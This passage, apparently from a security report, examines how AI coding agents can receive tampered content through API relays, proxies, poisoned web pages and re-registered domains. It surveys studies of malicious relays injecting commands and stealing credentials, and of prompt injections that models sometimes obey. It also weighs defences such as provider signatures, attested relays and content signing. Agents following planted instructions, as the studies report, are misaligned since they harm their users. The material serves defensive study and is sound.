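The server that the agent connects to may belong to a content delivery network and send a stored copy of the page. The agent can't tell whether the network fetched that copy over an encrypted connection, or whether anyone has altered it since.

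A company may use a gateway to inspect employees' web traffic. The company installs its own root certificate on each computer, and the gateway creates a certificate for every site that someone visits. The agent's tool receives a valid certificate for the site's domain, signed by the company, and cannot examine the site's own certificate. It therefore depends entirely on how carefully the gateway checks the real site. If the tool doesn't recognize the company's root certificate, every connection through the gateway fails, which may tempt a developer to switch verification off.

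A proxy can also pass on encrypted data that it can't read and can't change without detection. For example, curl can make one TLS connection to the proxy and a second one through it to the website, and it verifies each separately.

An agent that uses a search engine may read only the stored text in the search results and never contact the site. TLS then proves that the text came from the search company. The site's certificate mattered only when the search company's crawler visited the page, which might have been weeks earlier. If the crawler visited during a hijack, the false page could stay in the index long after the hijack ended.

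A hosted fetching service creates a similar gap, although the delay is usually shorter. The service connects to the site, checks the certificate, extracts the text and sends it to the agent. A well-run service could make stricter checks than a short Python script does, but the developer has to trust the operator's account of those checks because the agent receives only text.

The page then has to reach the model, which usually runs on the provider's computers. The agent program puts the page's text into its next request, so a model API relay could alter the text even if the page arrived intact on the developer's machine.

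In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, to estimate how common relays are. A custom connection to a model made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted the user's own credentials or a custom address. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because applications popular on a relay already work with relays. The survey also doesn't show how many of their users send traffic through a third party.

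### Why two encrypted connections don't make one guarantee

Suppose the agent reaches its model provider through one relay, with correctly configured TLS on both sides. For the agent to receive exactly what the model wrote, three things have to be true:

1. The relay received what the provider sent.
2. The relay sent on what it had received.
3. The agent received what the relay sent.

TLS checks the first and third statements, but nothing checks the second. The relay holds the keys for its connection to the agent, so it can attach a correct integrity tag to any text it sends. If it changes a package name in the model's reply, the agent's software still finds a valid certificate and an intact record, because the relay did send that text.

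Someone attacking the network from outside needs a fraudulent certificate or a broken cipher to do this. A relay needs neither, because the user has chosen it as the endpoint. Stricter TLS settings don't help, since they only make the agent more certain that it has reached the relay.

The problem grows when relays are chained. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys it from a wholesaler, and the wholesaler uses OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company running the model. Four parties hold the plaintext, and the developer chose only one of them.

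An MCP server also receives tool calls in plaintext and can return false results even over a secure connection. It normally sees only calls to its own tools, whereas a model relay handles the whole conversation.

### What happened on 428 relays

None of this shows that relays abuse their position. To look for evidence of abuse, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free relays from public communities.

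Crosley, who worked from the full paper, explains that the researchers tested each relay by running a coding agent in a sandbox, giving it realistic programming tasks and sending its requests through the relay. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. Another AI agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. The researchers also exposed planted credentials to the relays, including keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

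A relay counted as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. An AWS credential counted as touched only if someone later used it.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Hid the injection from simple tests | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Led to the use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
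| Emptied a planted Ethereum account | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that 18 relays abused credentials. They probably added the Ethereum theft to the 17 AWS cases. Liu and colleagues list the two separately in their own summary, so 17 is the right figure for AWS credentials.

With only one malicious relay among the 28 paid ones, the study can't show whether paying makes a user safer. The true number of malicious relays could also be higher than the study found, because some attacked only under particular conditions. One behaved normally for its first 50 requests, so a short test would have missed it, and others may have had conditions that the researchers never met. The credential results are also a little ambiguous, because if a relay forwards its traffic to another relay, the thief may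 be further along the chain.

These rates don't apply to relays in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language resellers and communities, and the researchers left out companies' private gateways and invitation-only services. Nine malicious relays among 428 is still a lot, since a relay can control which commands run on a developer's computer.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys. Other people found the decoys and built them into their own services, which brought in traffic from 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking its user for approval. Crosley points out that these users could not have known their requests passed through the decoys.

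An honest operator can also run vulnerable software. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports two serious flaws in LiteLLM, which many companies use to connect their applications to model providers. Crosley describes another flaw that let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send its provider credentials to a destination the user chose. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026 someone published malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

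### Can the agent detect a changed reply?

Fu and colleagues studied how coding agents respond when a relay alters the model's reply. They prepared 400 malicious changes, from crude replacements to changes with a matching explanation, and tested them on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without extra protection, none of the agents blocked any of them. Lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed each reply helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack.

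An agent program is built to carry out the tool calls it receives, and it has no copy of the original reply to compare them with. An approval prompt may still stop a strange command if the user reads it and recognises the problem.

Ordinary software tests may also miss the change. Luo and colleagues used a test relay to weaken the security of code that five models wrote for a set of programming problems, without breaking the code's normal functions. Of the altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness. The best content detector tested caught 30% of these changes when set to allow false alarms on 5% of unaltered code.

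Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install alone. The first blocks downloads from unapproved domains and installations of unapproved packages. Crosley reports that it stopped every attack in a synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about it got past it every time. The second scores each tool call for suspicious features. It caught 89% of plain attacks and about half of the disguised ones, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. The third logs requests and replies, which can help an investigator afterwards but does not prevent attacks. None of them can show that a tool call came from the model, so a better remedy has to restore the missing link between the two connections.

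### Signatures from the model provider

Luo and colleagues propose to do this with a signature scheme called sign-c. It borrows an idea from email, where the sender's mail system can sign a message so that the recipient can verify it after other servers have handled it. A small program at the provider, called the gateway, signs the parts of a reply that make the agent act. Another small program next to the agent, called the shim, checks the signature before the agent receives the reply.

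Signing the whole reply would cause trouble, because honest relays often reformat it. They may reorder fields or change the spacing, and either would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes. In sign-c, the gateway first reduces the reply to its tool calls, in order, and the reason the model stopped writing. It puts these into a standard form and signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

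Here *s* is the session, *t* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request and *c* is the part of the reply that triggers actions. *κ* converts each into the standard form, and *H* is a hash function. If a relay changes the package name in an installation command, *H*(*κ*(*c*)) changes and the signature no longer matches. A relay can't reuse an old signed reply either, because the session or turn number would be wrong.

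The relay could remove the signature and present the provider as one that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the shim must already have a list of the providers that sign and their public keys, and treat a missing signature from any of them as an error. The relay can still drop a reply, but the user would notice.

In tests by Luo and colleagues, sign-c rejected every altered reply and none of 694 legitimate ones. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 0.4%. The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. The legitimate traffic included reordered fields and changed spacing, but no replies that a relay had translated from one provider's format into another's, although such translation is a common reason to use a relay.

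The user still has to trust the provider, its signing key and the shim. The shim can download the provider's public key over TLS from the provider's website, but then a fraudulent certificate for that site could defeat the scheme. If the key comes with the shim instead, the user has to trust whoever distributes the shim.

The signature also doesn't cover the model's ordinary prose. If a user personally acts on a recommendation in the reply, they can't use sign-c to check whether a relay changed the wording.

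The shim also signs outgoing requests, which should help protect a fetched page on its way to the model. But Luo and colleagues define the standard form in terms of tool calls and don't make clear whether it includes the text that tools return. An optional layer encrypts the body of each message between the shim and the gateway, so a relay couldn't alter a page inside it without detection.

The main obstacle is that the provider has to take part. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and that the MCP specification had no mechanism for signing them. Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway on a test relay, so they measured low overhead for the software, not for a service that anyone can use.

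### Relays in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues designed a relay called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. It prevents the operator from reading or changing the reply, rather than checking it afterwards.

AEGIS uses an enclave, a protected area of a computer where even the operating system can't read or alter a running program. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program inside and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains this hash and the enclave's encryption key. A small program on the user's side sends the request only if the signature is valid and the hash matches the one it expects.

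The agent's TLS connection ends inside the enclave, which opens a second connection to the model provider. The code linking the two connections is known, and the user can check that it passes messages on unchanged. The provider's address is fixed in the program, so the operator can't redirect requests to their own server. The operator still handles accounts and billing outside the enclave.

Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of relay attack, including altered tool calls and stolen credentials. All four worked against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request.

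Users have to trust the hardware maker and the program that checks the attestation. The design doesn't cover attacks that extract secrets physically or by observing the processor's behaviour. An attestation only identifies the code in the enclave, so someone has to read that code to find out whether it is harmless. Xie and colleagues kept the critical part to 851 lines to make this practical. When they planted ten faults in the code, one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

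AEGIS also depends on the certificate system for its connection to the provider. Xie and colleagues exclude the case where a CA issues a fraudulent certificate for the provider's domain. An attacker who hijacked that domain, as others did with Google's in September 2026, could therefore impersonate the provider to the enclave. The operator can also choose which account handles a request, see the length and timing of messages, and make requests fail.

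A provider's signature is the stronger remedy because it works across any number of relays, however they are built. AEGIS is easier to introduce because a company can run it for its own staff without waiting for a provider. Neither will do much to stop the resellers in the 428-relay study unless customers demand such protection, because operators who steal credentials have no reason to install software that would stop them.

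Both remedies also assume that the provider is honest and secure. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the security firm Dragos put fake secrets into about two million prompts, and that attackers later used some of them at three AI providers. This is evidence of theft, but it doesn't show that anyone altered a reply. However, an intruder who could change the model's output before the gateway signed it would get a valid signature, and AEGIS would deliver the result. The same is true when a poisoned page has misled the model, because the provider's signature covers what the model wrote, regardless of what it had read.

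## What does signing the content itself add?

A website or software maker can sign its own content, much as sign-c signs a model's replies. The agent's software can then check the page even if it comes from a stored copy, a volunteer's mirror or a relay, because none of these intermediaries has the signing key. TLS protects only a single connection, which Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) give as a reason for their internet standard, *HTTP Message Signatures*.

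### How signing works

Suppose the library's maintainers want to sign their installation page. They create a private key, keep it on a computer other than the web server, and publish the matching public key. They then do the following for each new version of the page:

1. They compute a hash *h* = *H*(*v*, *t*, *m*), where *m* is the page, *v* its version number and *t* an expiry date.
2. They use the private key to compute a signature *s* on *h*.
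3. They publish *m*, *v*, *t* and *s* together.

The agent's fetching tool hashes the page it received and uses the public key to check *s* against that hash. If anyone has changed even one letter of the page, the hash differs and the check fails. But the tool also needs three things that the signature doesn't supply.

A tool that checks a signature needs the signer's real public key, because an attacker can sign a false page with their own key and send the matching public key along with it. A key downloaded from the signer's website is only as safe as the site's certificate. A tool that stored the key on an earlier visit avoids this problem, but it then needs a safe way to get the new key when the signer changes it.

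Content signing needs a rule for unsigned pages, because an attacker can remove the signature. Browsers now have such a rule for scripts. *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Weiss, 2025) describes a header that lets a site require every script to pass an integrity check. *Intent to prototype and ship* (Kilic, 2025), which proposed adding the header to Firefox, reports that Chrome and WebKit, the engine behind Safari, had it by July 2025.

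Finally, signed content needs protection against replay. An old installation page still has a valid signature, even if it recommends a release with a known security hole. The tool can reject any version older than the newest it has seen, but on a first visit it can only check the expiry date. Short expiry periods help, but they require the maintainers to sign often, which may tempt them to keep the key on the web server, where an intruder could use it.

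### Fixed hashes and the KLAYswap script

The simplest scheme uses no key. With Subresource Integrity, a web developer writes the expected hash of a script into the page that loads it, and the browser refuses to run the script if its hash doesn't match. The current draft of the standard, W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), describes this as a way to verify that a file arrived without unexpected manipulation. Web Almanac's *Security* found such hashes on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages in 2025. A page can count towards those figures even if it protects only one of its scripts.

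A hash of the Kakao script in KLAYswap's page would have stopped the 2022 theft as the attackers carried it out, because customers' browsers would have refused to run the altered script. But attackers who hijacked KLAYswap's own site could have replaced the page and the hash together. Birge-Lee and colleagues explain that hashes reduce the connections worth attacking to one, the connection to the site itself.

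A fixed hash also fails whenever the file changes legitimately. The address of Kakao's script contained no version number, so Kakao could presumably update the file at any time. KLAYswap would have had to publish a new hash at the same moment. WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a proposal for browsers, calls such coordination practically impossible.

The problem is worse for most of what an agent reads, because documentation, news and price lists are meant to change, and nobody can give the agent the hash of a page that its author hasn't written yet. Fixed hashes suit files that should never change, such as a particular release of a package. The check also works outside a browser. A Node.js web client, documented in *Subresource Integrity*, can apply it to a program's own requests if the program already knows the right hash.

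### Training data that changed after collection

Research on training data shows the drawbacks of applying fixed hashes to ordinary web content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten image datasets that are lists of web addresses with captions or labels. For reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, the datasets' makers don't distribute the images, so each user downloads them separately, sometimes years later. Some of the domains have expired by then, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses.

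Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They served no images, but they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also got Let's Encrypt certificates for the domains, so downloaders would have seen no TLS warning.

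Changing a tiny share of a dataset can be enough to poison a model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of cases. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

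Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that the download program could discard any image that no longer matched. This reliably detects a swapped image, but it also discards many harmless ones. They had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The check would have discarded 62% of the available images, apparently because websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded them. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

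Six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. But the practice didn't become standard, and three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still described targeted attacks on LAION as fairly easy because so many of its links were dead, and repeated the objection that hashes exclude re-encoded images.

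A hash also can't help if the content was already bad when someone computed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia before moderators reverted them. A hash of that snapshot would have matched the vandalized text. The researchers proposed delaying each snapshot so that it could include moderators' corrections. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

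An agent that stored a hash of every page it visited would have the same trouble as the dataset users. It would detect when a stranger took over an expired domain and changed the page, but it would raise the same alarm whenever the maintainers corrected a typo.

### Signatures for content that changes

Signatures allow updates because the verifier stores a public key instead of a hash, and the publisher signs each new version. WICG's proposal does this for scripts. The web page names a public key, and the server sends the script with a signed hash. The browser checks the signature, compares the signing key with the one in the page, and then checks that the script matches the signed hash. This would have stopped KLAYswap's attackers too, since they would have had no signing key.

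WICG warns that the signature shows only who signed a script, so someone could substitute another script signed with the same key, or replay an old version with a known flaw. Using a separate key for each library is a fairly simple remedy for the first problem, but the proposal leaves replay unsolved. It also allows only one signature algorithm, Ed25519, which uses an elliptic curve about the same size as ones Valsorda suspects are weak. Fixed SHA-256 hashes don't depend on elliptic curves.

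Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) scheduled the feature for Chrome 141, which came out that September. Only Chrome and Edge support it, according to Web Platform DX's *Signature-based resource integrity*.

The browser feature builds on HTTP Message Signatures (Backman et al.). In that standard, the sender chooses which parts of a message to sign and covers the body by signing a header that contains the body's hash. An intermediary can reorder the headers or convert the message to another version of HTTP without breaking the signature. Each application that uses the standard has to decide which parts a signature must cover, where the verifier finds the key, and which algorithms to accept.

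The best-known use of this standard with agents protects websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that bots and agents sign their requests so that sites can tell who is visiting. CHEQ, a company that sells bot detection, lists Google, Shopify and OpenAI among those already signing. Signing a request does not help the agent check whether the page it gets back is authentic.

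The table compares these schemes with the others that an agent might meet.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who holds the key | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subresource Integrity | One exact script or stylesheet | Nobody, since it uses a hash | About a quarter of web pages in 2025 |
| Signature-based integrity | Any version of a script | The script's publisher | Chrome and Edge only |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Chosen parts of a request or reply | Whoever sends the message | Several large companies sign bots' requests; signed web pages are rare |
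| Signed HTTP Exchanges | A web page and its address | The site's owner or delivery network | Only in browsers based on Chromium; few sites |
| C2PA content credentials | Mainly images, video and audio, with their editing history | Camera makers, software companies and publishers | Some cameras, editing programs and AI image generators |
| npm and PyPI attestations | A package and a record of its build | The build process, for a few minutes | Optional on both registries |
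| The Update Framework (TUF) | A software repository's list of current files | The repository's operators | Sigstore and some update systems |
| MCP registry entries | The name and publisher of an MCP server | No signature on the tool descriptions | The official registry checks publishers' names |

Signed HTTP Exchanges come closest to what an agent would need for ordinary pages. A site signs a page together with its address and an expiry date at most seven days away, and any other server can then deliver it. Google developed the format, partly so that its search engine could load results faster. Mozilla considered it harmful, and neither Firefox nor Safari adopted it. Signing requires a special certificate for the domain, so a hijacker who obtained one could sign pages too.

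The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for signed statements about where a picture or recording came from and how it was edited. Websites often strip these statements from uploaded files, and the statements offer little to an agent that mostly reads text.

Software packages have the most developed signing system. A service called Sigstore lets developers sign packages without having to guard a key for years. The build process proves to Sigstore which code repository it is running for, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, signs the finished package, and records the signature in a public log. The npm and PyPI registries, which host packages for JavaScript and Python, publish the resulting attestations alongside the packages. The Update Framework (TUF) guards against replay, in which a dishonest mirror passes off an old release as the newest.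 Under TUF, a repository's operators frequently sign a small, short-lived statement of which files are current.

Tool descriptions in MCP have much less protection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that look legitimate to the agent but hide instructions in these descriptions. The official registry checks that a publisher controls the account or domain in a server's name, but it doesn't vouch for the code or the description. Signed descriptions would reveal changes made by outsiders, but a dishonest publisher could sign a harmful one. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a plugin can also turn malicious in a later update under the same identity.

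### When the signed software is malicious

In 2020, customers of SolarWinds installed updates to Orion, the company's program for managing computer networks. Intruders had broken into the company's build system and added a backdoor before SolarWinds signed the files. Up to 18,000 customers received the backdoor. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it since signing.

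Attestations are meant to provide more information than such a signature by also recording where and how the build ran. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of JavaScript libraries, and every file had a valid attestation. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers got their code into TanStack's real release process through a shared cache and stole the temporary credential that the process used to identify itself. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release process and main branch, but they did not prove that only TanStack's code had run in that process.

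The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack hit the company the same day. Outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

SLSA is a set of security levels for building software. Several reports said the TanStack attestations met level 3, but the SLSA project says npm's system reaches only level 2, which authenticates the record of the build. Level 3 also requires the build service to keep builds from affecting one another and to keep signing credentials out of their reach. The project says these requirements would have blocked the attack. It has its own standard to defend, but the claim is convincing because the attackers depended on the shared cache and the exposed credential.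 The project concedes that even level 3 doesn't show that the source code is harmless.

A much simpler check might have limited the damage. TanStack's own tests caught a problem, and both release runs that published the malware failed. A failed run should not publish a new package, so an automatic alert when one did could have exposed the attack within minutes.

Three weeks later, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 of the company's npm packages. Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, puts their combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. These packages had valid attestations too. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attackers ran a counterfeit release process from short-lived side branches and never touched the protected main branch. If the attestations named the branch, as TanStack's did,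 a rule that accepted only builds from the main branch should have rejected the packages, though it would not have helped in the TanStack case.

Independent rebuilding can catch some of these attacks. Someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. This works only if the build produces identical files each time. A clean rebuild of TanStack's source would have differed from the poisoned package, but in the Red Hat case the malicious changes were in the repository, so anyone who rebuilt from the attackers' version would have reproduced the malware.

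Attestations are still useful against impostors. A stranger who registers a package under a familiar or abandoned name can't produce an attestation from the real maintainers' repository. That would help with the untrusted sources that Bagmar and Saraf found coding agents fail to notice, and with the unregistered package names in companies' documentation. But the agent's software has to know which repository to expect, because the stranger can get a valid attestation from their own repository.

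### Most of the web is unsigned

Nearly all web traffic uses HTTPS, but far fewer pages are themselves signed. Birge-Lee and colleagues note that the web has no universal way to authenticate content. An agent that refused unsigned pages could therefore read very little. If it accepts them, an attacker can avoid the signature check by leaving the page unsigned.

HTTPS spread partly because a site can turn it on without changing its pages. Signing content takes more work. Many sites assemble each page when a visitor arrives, adding comments, advertisements or prices, so the server would need access to the signing key. An intruder on that server could then get their own text signed. Signing on a separate computer avoids this risk, but it works only for pages that are the same for every visitor.

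The signature also has to reach the agent. It covers the page's original bytes, so the fetching tool must check it before reducing the page to text. An agent that reads an extract from a search engine or a hosted fetching service usually has neither the original page nor the signature.

A more workable rule is to require signatures only where the agent's software already expects them. Package installation is the obvious place to start because each release is a fixed file, the registries already store hashes and some attestations, and a bad package can run code on the developer's machine. The maintainers in the example could also sign their installation page, but they have little reason to until agents check for signatures, and agent developers have little reason to add that check while so few pages are signed.

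## What poisoned content arrives over a correctly authenticated connection?

The attackers who poisoned TanStack's packages first had to compromise its release process. Poisoning a page that an agent might read is usually easier. Anyone can put up a website, post on someone else's, or register a domain that its owner has let lapse. The agent then reads the attacker's text even though TLS, certificate transparency and DNSSEC all work as designed.

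### Five routes, by who controls the site

| Who controls the site | TLS | CT logs | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker, who registered it | Valid certificate for the attacker's own domain | Show a certificate that the domain's owner requested | Passes if the attacker signs the domain |
| A reputable company that hosts other people's text | The company's usual certificate | Show nothing new | Passes, because the address is right |
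| A legitimate owner whose server someone has hacked | The owner's usual certificate | Show nothing new | Passes, because the address is right |
| A stranger who registered an expired domain | Valid certificate for the new owner | Show a new certificate, which the new owner is entitled to | Passes if the new owner signs the domain |
| Whoever owns an address that a search engine or model wrongly supplied | Valid certificate for the wrong name | Show nothing improper | Passes for the wrong name |

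If the domain is unsigned, the resolver still accepts the answer, so the agent detects no difference. The routes can also overlap. Attackers owned the fake documentation site that Zscaler found, and search results led people and agents to it.

A reputable host can make matters worse, because its reputation extends to everything it hosts. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a real case in which someone asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for Wells Fargo's login page. The top link led to an imitation of the bank's site on Google Sites, a free service where anyone can publish a page. The connection really was to Google, so an agent told to trust Google's domains would have accepted the page.

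Hacked sites are the hardest of the five to count. An intruder who edits a page leaves no trace in the CT logs, and anyone who later crawls the site would probably assume the owner wrote the text.

### How many pages contain planted instructions?

Khodayari and colleagues published the largest count of indirect prompt injections on web pages. They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, and searched for 3,963 phrases typical of these injections. Many of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about the attack, so two reviewers sorted them, partly in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

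That figure is a minimum, because a search for known English phrases misses disguised wording, other languages and pages that merely contain false information. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

Khodayari and colleagues then added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, which brought the total to 15,387. The table gives the main purposes they inferred. An injection can have more than one purpose.

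| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Make the system run a destructive command | 157 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of the people who write these injections seem annoyed with AI scrapers or want to keep them out, and few are trying to steal from an agent's user. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of cases. The text tends to stay up. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

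Google ran a similar search on several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, had its Gemini model judge whether the text fitted the page around it, and gave the results to human reviewers. They found pranks, attempts to win better treatment in AI answers, and requests that agents stay away. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published.

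Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend.

Security companies have found what look like criminal attempts to make agents send money on live websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found one page with a complete PayPal transaction for agents to carry out and another that steered payments towards a donation link. The same templates appeared on several domains, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

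Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the technique "actively weaponized". Its main example is a scam advertisement for military-style glasses, found in December 2025, with hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked against a deployed ad checker. It grades an attack's severity by the attacker's intent because it can rarely see whether the attack succeeded. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells filters against such pages. The evidence supports Unit 42's claim that criminals are trying this, but it doesn't show that they are gaining much from it.

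### What agents meet when they search

Agents don't visit web pages at random, so a crawl may not reflect what they read. Faisal (2026), in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, reports that AIR Security, a security company, tested search results instead. It sent 4,719 queries to each of eight search services that agents use. The queries were based on recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed real software bugs. In 534 searches, or about 1.4% of the total, the results included content already known to be malicious. The rate for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%.

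This rate looks far higher than one page in 124,000 partly because AIR counted imitation package pages and ordinary malware as well as planted instructions, and partly because one search returns several pages. But some of the gap is probably real, because attackers want their pages to be found. In one case, they built a page that linked to malware and designed it to rank first in searches for cryptocurrency projects.

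At AIR's average rate, a coding agent that runs 100 searches in a week would be offered something malicious once or twice. AIR hasn't released its queries or its scanner, so nobody else can check the figure yet.

### Does the model obey?

A planted instruction has no effect unless a model follows it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found, gave each one to 13 models in four page formats, and asked for a summary of the page. They read all 5,200 answers, and their counts add up to 81 runs (1.6%) in which the model followed the planted instruction.

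| Format of the page | Followed the instruction | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The plain-text result matters most for agents because many fetching tools reduce a page to text. The original HTML contains clues that a sentence is out of place, such as a style that hides it from people. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the sentence looks like any other. Small models did worst, following 8% of the instructions in plain text.

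The rates for HTML and complete responses are low partly because those inputs were often too long for the model, which then produced nothing usable. In six runs, the model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway.

Experiments with better-written text give very different results. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted instructions in README files, which introduce a software project and explain how to install it. The instructions presented sending private files elsewhere as part of the setup. A commercial agent that could use the whole computer sent the files in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in a related user study noticed the planted text.

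*SafeSearch* (2025) tested 15 models as search agents that came across unreliable websites. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, against GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Reminders to be careful helped little.

These results are compatible. Khodayari and colleagues used crude text written by strangers, and a model that summarises a page has no reason to obey orders on it. An agent that installs software is supposed to follow the README, so a harmful step can pass as one more instruction. The 85% and 90.5% figures are also maximums, so the average rates were presumably lower. The fake documentation site falls in between. Criminals wrote it, and it led four of the 26 models Zscaler tested to pay.

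Attackers' lack of effort, then, may be what protects most agents today. The low success rate of the injections now on the web is a poor guide to how an agent would cope with an attacker who knew its task.

### Domains that change hands

Links to a domain remain after it expires. The Hacker News' *Domain Security* cites an estimate by Infoblox, which sells DNS security, that new owners registered about 50,400 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026. That figure covers only generic endings such as .com, and adding country endings raises it to around 65,000. The Hacker News reports that criminals spent nearly $7 million on such domains to send visitors to scams and malware, though many of the buyers may be harmless.

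Search engines can keep a site's ranking after the site has gone. AIR Security ran about 2,000 queries typical of AI assistants, examined some 6,500 sites, and found 36 domains that still appeared in the results although nobody owned them any more (Antipov, 2026, *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*). Anyone could have registered one of these domains and received the agents that the search engine sent there.

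About one site in 180 (36 of 6,500) was affected. AIR presented these domains as a possible route for mass attacks, but offered no proof that anyone had used them that way. A month later, according to Faisal, AIR listed re-registered domains among the attack patterns in its test of search services. Faisal gives no count for them.

Authors also cite domains that they never owned. Writers of technical examples often need a stand-in address and make one up. Names such as example.com are reserved for this purpose and nobody can register them, but a stranger may already own an invented name or may register it later. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold found such stand-in domains in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task. The domains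 were redirecting some visitors to scams.

The best evidence that agents follow such references is still TechRadar's report on unclaimed names in companies' documentation files. The documentation and the connection to the package registry were both authentic, and the only problem was that the names had lost their owners or never had any.

### Addresses that a model invents

Language models sometimes produce a web address that sounds right but doesn't exist. An agent that tries the address gets an error until someone registers the domain. The lookup then succeeds, and the new owner can get a valid certificate for the domain.

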